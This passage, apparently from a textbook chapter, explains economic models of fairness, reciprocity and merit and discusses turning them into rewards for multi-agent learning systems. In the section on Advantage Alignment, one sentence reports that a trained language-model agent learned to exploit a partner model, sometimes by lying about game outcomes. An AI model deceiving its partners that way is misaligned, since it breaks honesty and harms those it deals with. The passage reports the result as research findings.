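The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the player cares about the group, and $\delta$ sets how much of that concern is for the worst-off rather than the total. The model can account for the 54 percent who preferred (575, 575, 575) to (900, 300, 600). The equal outcome gives the chooser 25 less and the group 75 less in total, but raises the smallest payoff by 275. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chooser prefers the equal outcome if $\delta$ is above about 0.29.

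### When giving has a price

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient gains exactly what the giver gives up, so the total never changes and the game cannot separate people who want a large total from people who want equal shares. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied how much the giver had to give up for each point the recipient gained. They gave 176 economics students eight or eleven decisions such as "divide 60 tokens", with each token worth one point if kept and two points if passed to a stranger, so the student gave up half a point for each point the stranger gained. Across the decisions, this amount ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. They paid each student for one decision drawn at random.

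Andreoni and Miller first checked whether a stable utility function could have produced each student's choices. No such function fits a student who picks split A over B in one decision and picks B in another where A was affordable with money left over. Only 18 students broke a rule of this kind, and only three did so by more than a trivial amount. By comparison, 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random broke the rules on the eight basic decisions.

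The function that fitted best has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$U = \left(a\,x_s^{\,r} + (1-a)\,x_o^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

where $x_s$ is the payoff to oneself and $x_o$ the payoff to the other person. The share parameter $a$ measures selfishness. The exponent $r$, which is at most 1, measures how readily the person accepts unequal payoffs in exchange for a larger total. If giving a point costs $p$ points, the best split satisfies

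$$\frac{x_s}{x_o} = \left(\frac{a\,p}{1-a}\right)^{e}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which the ratio of the two payoffs changes when the price of giving changes by one percent. Andreoni and Miller write it with a minus sign. A person with a high elasticity gives a lot when giving is cheap and little when it is expensive, which raises the total and makes the payoffs unequal. A person with zero elasticity keeps the ratio fixed, whatever that does to the total.

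The table shows the best split for someone with $a = 0.5$ and 60 tokens, with the person's own points first. In the third column, a token is worth one point if kept and two if passed. In the fourth, it is worth two if kept and one if passed.

| Exponent $r$ | Elasticity | Giving a point costs half a point | Giving a point costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | (0, 120) | (120, 0) |
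| 0 (the limit) | 1 | (30, 60) | (60, 30) |
| Towards minus infinity | 0 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |

Requiring equality loses a third of the available points in the last row. In the first row, no points are lost, but one person gets them all. The function is a weighted sum when $r = 1$, approaches a weighted product as $r$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $r$ goes to negative infinity.

Andreoni and Miller found people at both ends of this scale. Forty students kept everything in every decision, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. After assigning everyone else to the nearest pattern, they counted 47 percent as selfish, 30 percent as equalisers and 22 percent as maximisers of the total. Those who only roughly equalised payoffs had an estimated elasticity of 0.74, against about 3 for those who only roughly maximised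 the total. With the estimated $a$ of 0.65, such an equaliser keeps 1.6 points for each point given when the price is one, and about as many as they give when the price falls to a half, so the price affects how equal the outcome is even for these people.

This function can't represent envy if both payoffs have positive weights, but Andreoni and Miller also found some envy. They gave 34 of the students fixed holdings, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and let them set the value of every token from 0 to 10 cents. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person, even though this cost them money. Only one student ever chose zero.

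As a reward, the function has some practical advantages over a penalty on payoff gaps. It usually produces intermediate gifts, and multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the chosen proportions unchanged. But it requires payoffs of zero or more, because a fractional power of a negative number generally has no real value. If agents can lose points, a programmer would have to shift the rewards upwards first, and the size of the shift would change how the agent shares.

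### Three-person choices and who made them

Gap aversion, concern for the total and concern for the worst-off often lead people to choose the same outcome. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reported choices designed to distinguish these motives. Students in introductory economics courses in Berlin each chose one of three ways to pay three people, knowing that they might be the second person. In the four treatments below, the second person's payoff was the same in all three options, so a selfish student had no reason to prefer any of them. About 30 students took part in each treatment.

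| Position of the second person | Options A, B and C | Percentage choosing A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3), (10, 8, 1) | 70, 27, 3 |
| Richest | (11, 12, 2), (8, 12, 3), (5, 12, 4) | 27, 20, 53 |
| Poorest | (14, 4, 5), (11, 4, 6), (8, 4, 7) | 60, 7, 33 |
| Middle | (21, 9, 3), (17, 9, 4), (13, 9, 5) | 40, 23, 37 |

In the first row, the Fehr-Schmidt function ranks C highest. Moving from A to C narrows the chooser's gap to the richest person by six and widens the gap to the poorest by four, and the function weights envy at least as heavily as guilt. Yet C is worse than A for both other people, and one student in thirty chose it. In the second row, the function ranks A highest because the chooser's combined lead over the others is smallest there. Most students preferred C, which gives the poorest person 4 instead of 2 but lowers the total from 25 to 21.

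The third row gives the clearest comparison between concern for gaps and concern for the total, because the chooser has the smallest payoff in every option and so concern for the worst-off does not affect the choice. More students favoured the total, but a third chose the smaller gaps. When Engelmann and Strobel pooled their treatments in a regression, the total and the minimum both predicted choices, and the Fehr-Schmidt gaps added nothing significant. When they left the minimum out, the gaps appeared highly significant. Some of the apparent evidence for gap aversion in such games may therefore come from people who are helping the poorest.

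Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that economics students choose a subject that teaches them in the first semester to value efficiency, which here means a large total. They repeated the third and fourth choices with economics and business students and with other people in Munich and Zurich. The Zurich non-economists in the table are law students, medical students and bank employees without a degree.

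| Participants | Poorest chooser: A, C (percent) | Middle chooser: A, C (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, economists | 58, 28 | 66, 23 |
| Munich, non-economists | 25, 54 | 27, 58 |
| Zurich, economists | 54, 31 | 54, 31 |
| Zurich, non-economists | 33, 52 | 38, 48 |

The economists behaved much like those in Berlin, and everyone else showed the opposite pattern. Political attitudes made no detectable difference. Fehr and colleagues also criticise the pooled regression because the total, the chooser's payoff and the two kinds of gap are linearly dependent. The regression has to omit at least one of them, and which variables look significant depends on which is omitted.

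This reply rebuts the claim that people in general put the total above equality, but it does less to defend the Fehr-Schmidt function itself. A preference for C when the chooser is poorest could come from comparing others' payoffs with one's own, from disliking inequality between anybody, or from wanting others to have less. The reply also did not repeat the first two choices in the table, where the function failed for a different reason. Fehr and colleagues say that a curved penalty, without the assumption that being behind hurts more than being ahead, could accommodate the first of these choices, but that would be a different function from the one in use.

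Recent experience also affects these choices. When economists played an ultimatum game first, the proportion choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in the fourth and 15 in the third. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum game made players see one another as opponents. A weight on the total that was estimated from one group of students in one kind of game is therefore a poor default for an agent that will work in a different setting.

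### The sum, the product and the minimum

Each of these functions describes the preferences of one player, who may give their own payoff more weight than other people's. A social welfare function combines everyone's payoffs into one number that ranks outcomes from no particular player's standpoint. A programmer can give that number as a shared reward to a whole team, or as the reward to a system that makes decisions for others. The simplest social welfare functions are the sum, the product and the minimum of the payoffs. Economists call the minimum maximin or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

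Suppose three players face three possible outcomes, X = (6, 6, 6), Y = (12, 8, 5) and Z = (20, 7, 3).

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Minimum | Fehr-Schmidt utility of the second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 216 | **6** | **6** |
| Y = (12, 8, 5) | 25 | **480** | 5 | 5.25 |
| Z = (20, 7, 3) | **30** | 420 | 3 | −0.5 |

The sum is highest in Z, the product in Y and the minimum in X. The last column uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. In Y, the second player is 4 behind one person and 3 ahead of the other, so the utility is 8 − 2 − 0.75 = 5.25. This player prefers X, which has the highest minimum. The first player, with the same parameters, gets a utility of 6 from X, 9.25 from Y and 12.5 from Z, and so prefers Z, which has the highest sum. Agents with the same fairness function can therefore still disagree about what to do.

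The sum counts a point equally whoever receives it, so an agent maximising it would take 3 points from the poorest player to give the richest 4. The minimum depends only on the lowest payoff. It scores (5, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 100) the same, and gives a learning agent no reward for helping anyone but the poorest.

The product depends on proportional changes. Doubling one payoff makes up for halving another, so an extra point raises the product more when it goes to someone who has few. Moving from Y to Z multiplies the first payoff by 1.67, the second by 0.88 and the third by 0.6, so the product falls to 0.875 of its previous value. Measuring one player's payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by a hundred and doesn't change the ranking, whereas it could reverse a ranking by the sum or the minimum. But a single zero payoff makes the product zero however well the others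 do, and two negative payoffs multiply to a positive number.

A programmer can also choose a rule between these three by using the constant-elasticity function with equal weights on all players. For these outcomes, it ranks Z highest if the exponent is above about 0.2, Y if it is between 0.2 and about −5.6, and X if it is lower. The exponent for Andreoni and Miller's inexact equalisers was −0.35, which is well inside the range for Y and far from the minimum. That estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from two-person choices in which people also favoured themselves.

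### A target angle between own and others' rewards

Psychologists measure how people weigh others' payoffs by plotting their choices on a graph, with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. The angle at which someone's choices tend to lie is their social value orientation. An angle of 0 degrees means that only their own payoff matters to them, 45 degrees that both count equally, and 90 degrees that only the other person's matters.

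Kevin McKee, Ian Gemp and colleagues (2020) turned this into a reward in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*:

$$R_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i^{*} - \theta\right|, \qquad \theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The agent's task reward is $r_i$, the average reward of the other agents is $\bar r_{-i}$, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is the target angle the programmer chose. The weight $w$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. The agent can compute its reward from its own task reward and the others' average, without knowing each agent's individual reward.

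If the agent has 9 and the others average 3, the angle is about 18 degrees, which misses a target of 45 by 27. If the agent has 3 and the others average 9, the angle is about 72 degrees and the miss is the same. With $w$ at 0.1 per degree, the agent's reward is 6.3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. If the agent in the second case can destroy the others' rewards until they too average 3, the penalty disappears and its reward rises to 3. An agent with a 45-degree target can therefore gain from destruction, as an envious agent can. Although the angle comes from research on how much people value others' payoffs, a penalty for missing the target angle is a form of gap aversion that uses ratios instead of differences.

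McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five in two simulated social dilemmas. In one, apples grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked, and in the other, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The team compared populations that shared one target angle with populations whose targets varied. Different angles produced recognisably different behaviour, and agents from the mixed populations learned policies that worked better with a wider range of partners. In a follow-up paper, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Udari Madhushani, McKee and colleagues found that training an agent against such a mixture improved its play with unfamiliar partners in some situations but not all. Both results support using the angle to create varied training partners, but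 neither shows that any particular angle is fair.

### A planner that sets taxes

The AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce, gave a social welfare function to an agent that takes no part in the economy it judges. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues (2020) describe it in *The AI Economist: Improving Equality and Productivity with AI-Driven Tax Policies*. Simulated workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A planner sets income tax rates by bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour, while the planner learns to maximise equality times productivity:

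$$W = \left(1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\,G\right)\times (x_1 + \dots + x_n)$$

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when every worker has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. $G$ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the differences in coins between every pair of workers.

When the two factors are multiplied, the total in the denominator of the Gini index cancels, which leaves the total number of coins minus the sum of all the pairwise gaps divided by $n-1$. This equals the sum of every worker's Fehr-Schmidt utility with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. For the three outcomes above, it is 18 for X, 18 for Y and 13 for Z, so this planner would be indifferent between X and Y.

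With four workers, an extra coin for the poorest adds 2 to the planner's reward, one for the next poorest adds 4/3, and one for the third poorest adds 2/3. A coin that stays with the richest adds nothing, because the larger gaps exactly cancel the larger total. The richest worker's output therefore raises the planner's reward only through the tax that the planner collects and redistributes.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an untaxed market, a version of the United States federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates from estimates of how income responds to tax. In simulation, the learned policy scored 16 percent higher on equality times productivity than the best of these, even though workers had learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. When the team tested a learned policy on people recruited online, it balanced equality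 and productivity only about as well as Saez's formula did.

The version that Zheng, Trott and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2022 added a check against theory. In a one-step economy simple enough for economists to solve, the planner found the tax policy that the theory predicts. It also outperformed the baselines when the team replaced equality times productivity with a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. This changes what counts as fair, because the original objective depends only on coins, so two workers with equal incomes count as equal even if one has worked twice as long.

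## Reciprocity and the judgement of intentions

Penalties on payoff gaps, weights on other people's payoffs and social welfare functions all rank outcomes by final payoffs alone, regardless of who caused them or what else that person could have done. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this assumption in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* with a small ultimatum game in which the proposer had at most two ways to divide a sum of ten. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2), and the experimenters varied the other.

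When the proposer could have offered 5/5 instead, 45 percent of responders refused an 8/2 split, with 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The refusal rate was 27 percent when the alternative was 2/8, 18 percent when the proposer had no alternative, and 9 percent when the only alternative was 10/0, which made 8/2 the more generous offer.

No function of final payoffs can produce these differences. In all four games, the responder chooses between having 2 while the proposer has 8 and both having nothing. The offer that the proposer didn't make affects neither utility, so the responder must make the same choice each time, and the function predicts a single refusal rate. With the Fehr-Schmidt function, this rate is the proportion of responders whose envy parameter is above 1/3, which would have to be 45 percent in one game and 9 percent in another to match the results. A curved penalty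 or a weight on the total payoff would change the predicted rate by the same amount in every game.

Payoffs still matter, since 18 percent refused an offer that the proposer could not avoid making. In another experiment by the same team, described in Fehr and Schmidt's handbook chapter, refusing cost each player 2 instead of everything. Refusing 8/2 then left the proposer with 6 and the responder with nothing, so the gap between them stayed at 6. An inequity-averse responder has no reason to refuse in this case, yet 19 percent did, compared with 56 percent when a refusal left both players with nothing. About a third of refusals therefore seem to be punishment for its own sake. This may be an underestimate, because by giving up 2 the responder could destroy only 2 of the proposer's money instead of 8.

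Responders also consider what the proposer knew. Kagel, Kim and Moser had players divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits of the money much more often if they knew the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

### Rabin's kindness score

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, had already turned this kind of judgement into a utility function for two players who choose at the same time. The function scores each player's kindness by comparing the payoff they give the other with the payoffs they could have given.

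The score starts from what player i believes player j will do. Given that belief, each of i's actions would give j some payoff. Let $x_j^{h}$ be the highest of these payoffs and $x_j^{\min}$ the lowest. Let $x_j^{l}$ be the lowest after setting aside wasteful actions, meaning those where another action would have made one player better off and neither worse off. Rabin takes the midpoint as the equitable payoff:

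$$x_j^{e} = \frac{x_j^{h} + x_j^{l}}{2}$$

Player i's kindness is the difference between what i gives and this midpoint, as a fraction of the whole range:

$$f_i = \frac{x_j - x_j^{e}}{x_j^{h} - x_j^{\min}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1/2. It is 0 if i gives exactly the midpoint, and Rabin also sets it to 0 if all of i's actions would give j the same payoff. Player i rates j's kindness in the same way, based on what i thinks j expects i to do. With $\tilde f_j$ for that rating, the utility is

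$$U_i = x_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

If i thinks j is being kind, $\tilde f_j$ is positive and i gains by being kind in return. If i thinks j is being unkind, $\tilde f_j$ is negative and i gains by being unkind.

Rabin applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff, and $X$ sets the size of the stakes.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
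|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4X, 4X | 0, 6X |
| Player defects | 6X, 0 | X, X |

Suppose both players expect cooperation. The player can give the other 4X by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the midpoint is 2X, cooperating scores 2X/4X = 1/2 and defecting scores −1/2. The other player also cooperates and scores 1/2. If both expect defection instead, the player can give 6X by cooperating or X by defecting. The midpoint is 3.5X, so cooperating again scores 1/2 and defecting −1/2, but the other player defects and scores −1/2. These scores give the following utilities.

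| What both players expect | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4X + 0.75 | 6X + 0.25 |
| Defection | −0.75 | X − 0.25 |

Cooperating is better when both players expect cooperation and $X$ is below 0.25, while defecting is better for any positive $X$ when both expect defection. At low stakes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fairness equilibria, Rabin's term for outcomes in which each player's action is the best available and everyone's beliefs are correct. At $X = 0.1$, for example, a player who expects cooperation gets 1.15 from cooperating and 0.85 from defecting, while one who expects defection gets −0.75 from cooperating and −0.15 from defecting. Two learning agents with this reward could settle into either pattern, depending on how they treated each other early in training.

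Rabin points out that unconditional altruism cannot explain both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. An altruist who gives up 2X to bring a cooperator 4X should be even more willing to give up X to bring a defector 5X. Inequity aversion can explain both. With a guilt parameter of 0.5 and X = 1, defecting on a cooperator is worth 6 − 3 = 3, while cooperating is worth 4. Cooperating with a defector earns nothing and incurs an envy penalty, so defecting is better. An observer who saw an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors therefore could not tell whether its reward was based on inequity aversion or reciprocity.

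The two rewards lead to different behaviour if the other player has no choice but to cooperate. In Rabin's model, someone with only one action can't be kind or unkind, so $\tilde f_j$ is 0 and the player defects for the extra money. The inequity-averse player still cooperates, because the payoffs are the same as before. In a related experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, two thirds of second movers responded kindly to a kind first move, but only one third did so when the first mover had been forced to make it. Rabin's model predicts the direction of this difference, although a pure reciprocator would never have repaid a forced move.

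### From a description to a reward

One problem with using Rabin's function as a reward is that it adds kindness scores, which have no units, to a payoff that has them. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 dollars, $X$ is 1 and both players defect. If the same amounts are entered in tens of dollars, $X$ becomes 0.1 and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Rabin wanted fairness to matter less as stakes rise, but the unit of a task reward is usually arbitrary.

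The score also depends on actions that nobody would take. Fehr and Schmidt call it disturbing that wasteful options have no effect on the equitable payoff but do widen the range in the denominator. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma could also wreck the game, getting 0 and leaving a cooperating partner with −4X. The score for cooperating would fall from 1/2 to 2X/8X = 1/4, and mutual cooperation would survive only if X were below 1/16. An artificial agent often has thousands of possible actions, and the very destructive ones would make the score for almost any ordinary favour negligible.

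The 1 in the utility function doesn't affect what a player does in a single game, because the other player's kindness doesn't depend on the player's choice. Rabin includes it so that people who have been badly treated end up with less utility than their material payoff, even if they take revenge. But he credits the economist Lones Smith with noticing that it also makes a mean player happier the nicer their victim is. Over repeated rounds, an agent can influence how others treat it, so including the 1 would reward it for attracting kindness that it doesn't return. Without the 1, the agent would lose reward for mistreating a kind partner, but mutual hostility would bring the same bonus as mutual kindness, because (−1/2)(−1/2) and (1/2)(1/2) are both 1/4.

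### Sequential games and unequal payoffs

In many games, one player sees the other's move before choosing. Rabin's equilibrium tests a plan only against the moves that the players expect. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the second player can therefore plan to cooperate whatever the first player does. If the first player cooperates, as expected, the model does not test the plan against a defection and so does not rule the plan out.

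In 2004 Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the model to sequential games with any number of players. In their version, players revise their beliefs about one another's intentions after each move, and their plans must be the best response from that point on, even at points they never expected to reach. A second player who sees a defection now concludes that the first player was unkind and has a reason to defect too. The model has an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates only if the first player did. In the ultimatum game, it also has an equilibrium in which the proposer makes an offer that the responder is certain to refuse, because each player can believe that the other means harm. The theory provides no formal way to rule out such implausible equilibria.

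Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measure kindness in money and do not divide by the range, so their fairness term multiplies one amount of money by another. If a programmer multiplies all payoffs by ten, the material payoff grows tenfold and the fairness term a hundredfold, which makes the agent more reciprocal. The same change would make an agent with Rabin's reward more selfish.

The four versions of the 8/2 game show what these measures capture. The table covers the case where the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer.

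| Proposer's other option | Percentage refusing 8/2 | Kindness of 8/2, Rabin's score | Kindness of 8/2, in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 45 | −1/2 | −1.5 |
| 2/8 | 27 | −1/2 | −3 |
| None | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10/0 | 9 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both measures correctly separate the two games in which the proposer could have been more generous from the two in which they could not. But Rabin's score for 8/2 is the same whether the alternative was 5/5 or 2/8, and the measure in money gives 8/2 its worst score when the alternative was 2/8. Responders were more willing to accept 8/2 in that case than when the alternative was 5/5, presumably because few people expect a stranger to take the small share for themselves. Neither measure accounts for what the kinder option would have cost the proposer, or explains why a responder would refuse an offer that the proposer had to make.

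Falk and Fischbacher's model, published in 2006, allows for such refusals by combining intentions with inequity aversion. It judges an action by whether it leaves a player ahead of or behind the other, then gives this judgement more weight if the other player could have changed the inequality. The weight is smaller if they had no choice, but it is still above zero. For a single response, a simplified version of the utility is

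$$U_i = x_i + q\,w\,\Delta\,d$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap created by the other's move (negative if i is behind), $d$ is the change that i's response makes to the other's payoff, $w$ is the weight for intention, and $q$ is the strength of i's reciprocity. The 8/2 offer puts the responder 6 behind, and refusing it takes 8 from a proposer who expected acceptance. With $q = 0.05$ and $w = 1$, refusing is worth 0.05 × (−6) × (−8) = 2.4, which is more than the 2 from accepting. If the proposer had no choice and $w$ is 0.5, refusing is worth 1.2 and the responder accepts. A responder with a larger $q$ would refuse in both cases.

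Fehr and Schmidt say that this combination fits the data better but is significantly more complex. The better fit also has limits. In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) tested the two best-established types of reciprocity model, one with an intention factor and one with a reference value, in twelve small ultimatum games played online by nearly 500 people. They found major differences between the models' predictions and people's behaviour.

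Evidence that people reward good intentions is weaker than evidence that they punish bad ones. In a trust game experiment, James Cox found that second movers returned about a third more than people who had received the same money without any decision by the sender. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels found no significant effect, and their second movers gave slightly more when the first mover had been unable to show any kindness. Falk and colleagues found that people returned significantly more after a gift from a person than after an identical gift from a random device. A programmer might still choose a single reciprocity weight for both kindness and harm, but it is hard to justify from the human data.

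The evidence on punishment isn't unanimous either. Cox and Deck found no significant punishment of intentions in the 5/5 version of the game when they ran it double-blind, so that even the experimenter didn't know who made which choice.

### What the agent must know

An agent whose reward penalises gaps between payoffs needs to observe only the payoffs. To judge whether a partner has been kind, it also needs to know what else the partner could have done and what payoffs would have resulted. It can work these out in a game with known rules, but in other settings it might see that a partner gave it two hours of computing time without knowing whether the partner had ten hours to spare or three.

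Rabin's function also requires the agent to know what its partner believed. Rabin illustrates this with a game in which two people each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both get nothing if they go to different events. If both go to the opera, the first player gets 2X and the second gets X, and if both go to the boxing, the payoffs are reversed. Suppose the second player chooses boxing. If she expected the first player to choose boxing too, her choice helps them both and her kindness score is 0. If she expected him to choose the opera, she has given up X to deprive him of 2X, and her score is −1. Her action and options are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the first player has to form a belief about what she expected him to do.

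An agent can record actions and payoffs, but it has to infer beliefs. This isn't a problem in equilibrium, where everyone's beliefs are correct by definition, but agents spend most of their training out of equilibrium. Two agents with the same reward function and the same record of events could therefore calculate different rewards if they had different models of their partners.

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, avoid beliefs by calculating reciprocity from the other player's choice and options alone. In the simplest version of their model, the second mover's utility is

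$$u = m + \theta y$$

where $m$ is the second mover's payoff, $y$ is the first mover's payoff, and $\theta$ is a weight that changes with how the first mover has behaved. To set it, they take the highest payoff that the second mover can still guarantee after the first mover's choice and subtract the payoff that a neutral choice would have left. Better treatment raises $\theta$ and worse treatment lowers it, possibly below zero. A responder to the 8/2 offer gets 2 + 8θ from accepting and 0 from refusing, and so refuses if $\theta$ is below −0.25.

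An agent could calculate this from the rules of the game and its partner's move, once somebody had decided which choice counts as neutral. The model's predictions depend heavily on that decision. If the neutral payoff were fixed at 5, the 8/2 offer would fall short by 3 in all four games, and the model would again predict the same refusal rate in each. Cox and colleagues fitted the model to the data from these games and found that responders' reference payoff depended on the proposer's options.

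### Conditional cooperation in learning agents

Researchers who build learning agents have mostly used substitutes for judging intentions. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer described an early one in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017). They trained one policy to maximise the players' combined reward and another to maximise the agent's own. During play, the agent compared the reward it had received with what it should have received from a cooperative partner. It followed the cooperative policy while its reward was high enough and the selfish policy when it was not. The agent didn't need to see its partner's actions, but it could mistake a run of bad luck for defection.

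More recent work trains language models to behave conditionally. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three repeated social dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated at the start. The team then used Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule but not the reward.

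The advantage of an action, $A$, is how much better the return was after that action than it was on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the agent's action in round $t$ gets the weight

$$A_t^{1} + \eta\,\gamma\,A_t^{2}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{1}$$

where 1 is the agent, 2 is its partner, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than average and negative if it has done worse. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and helps its partner by 3, and let $\eta\gamma = 1$. If the sum is 2, the weight is −1 + 6 = 5, and training makes the helpful action more likely. If the sum is −2, the weight is −7 and training makes it less likely.

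Like Rabin's utility, this term multiplies two measures, one of how the agent has been treated and one of how it treats its partner. But the first measure comes only from the agent's own results, so an agent that did badly because of its own mistake would get the same negative sum as one whose partner had cheated it.

In the first game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins over several rounds. Each round, the agents get private hands of rock, paper or scissors, which determine who values the coins at 10 each and who values them at 1. The agents exchange messages before making proposals, and then see each other's hands and proposals. Both do best in the long run if they tell the truth and let the coins go to whoever values them more. The second game, Split No-Comm, has three kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages. The table gives the average payoffs, with the first agent's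 payoff first.

| Pair of agents | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents did much better with each other than defectors did with each other, and lost little to a defector. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent took coins greedily after its partner had done so and went back to cooperating once its partner did. When the team trained a new agent for its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. When they did the same against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, the new agent learned to exploit the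 model, sometimes by lying about whose hand had won.

Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The successful results all come from one model family, Qwen-2.5, and when the team tried a model from another family with the same settings, all three runs broke down. Every game had only two players. During training, though not afterwards, the method also needs the partner's advantages, which a developer can calculate only with access to both agents' rewards.

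These agents show reciprocal behaviour without the motive behind it. Fehr and Fischbacher's *Why Social Preferences Matter* distinguishes reciprocity from cooperating or retaliating for future benefit, and the trained agents do the latter. Their reward is their own payoff, and punishing a greedy partner raises it by making cooperation the partner's best response. In a single ultimatum game with a stranger, this reward gives them no reason to refuse an 8/2 split.

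A reciprocal player would repay a partner who cooperates unconditionally, at least when the stakes are low. The Advantage Alignment agents instead took more than such a partner in both games (last row of the table), since a self-interested agent has little reason to hold back against someone who never retaliates.

None of the three games includes a partner who has no choice, so the agents could not learn from them the difference between a greedy offer and an unavoidable one. A language model can read a description of its partner's options, and it may have learned the distinction from human writing before this training began. Testing it on the four versions of the 8/2 game would be an easy way to find out.

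## Merit, procedure and social norms

In most of the games discussed so far, the experimenter supplied the money and neither player had done anything to deserve more than the other. An equal split is the obvious reference point in such games, but less so once people have worked for the money. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) agree with conservative critics that equalising everyone's welfare fails to hold people responsible for their choices. They credit John Rawls with starting a line of political philosophy that takes this objection seriously.

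Laboratory participants seem to take merit seriously. When people earned the role of proposer or dictator by scoring well on a general knowledge quiz, and were told they had earned it, they acted significantly more selfishly than in the ordinary game, even though the possible payoffs were the same. Earning the role probably changed their sense of entitlement, meaning the share people think someone deserves given effort, luck, property or the procedure followed. A function of final payoffs alone cannot account for these factors.

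### Dividing money that people have earned

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), ran a dictator game in which the players first produced the money. They gave 96 first-year business students in Norway 300 kroner each, about 50 dollars, and randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled their investment. Students could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games with different partners, up to 300 in all, and kept what they did not invest. In each game, the two players then saw each other's rate of return, investment and income, and each proposed a division of their combined income. One randomly chosen proposal from one of the two games was paid out in real money.

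Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals of fairness that a player might hold. Strict egalitarians want to divide the total equally, whoever produced it. Libertarians want each player to have what he or she produced. Liberal egalitarians hold players responsible for their investment, which they chose, but not for their rate of return, which was luck. They therefore give each player a share of the total equal to that player's share of the investment.

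Suppose A invests 100 at a return of 2 and B invests 200 at a return of 4. A produces 200 and B produces 800, so they have 1,000 to divide.

| Ideal | Fair amount for player 1 | A and B in the example | Estimated percentage of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | $X/2$ | 500, 500 | 43.5 |
| Liberal egalitarian | $X\,q_1/(q_1+q_2)$ | 333, 667 | 38.1 |
| Libertarian | $a_1 q_1$ | 200, 800 | 18.4 |

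Here $X$ is the total income, $q$ is a player's investment and $a$ is the rate of return. Few people give away everything that their ideal requires, so the model also includes a taste for money. A player who keeps $y$ and considers $m$ to be the fair amount has the utility

$$V = w\,y - \frac{b\,(y - m)^2}{2X}$$

where $w$ is the weight on money and $b$ the weight on fairness. Keeping one more krone adds $w$ and increases the penalty at a rate of $b(y-m)/X$. The two are equal at

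$$y^{*} = m + \frac{w}{b}X$$

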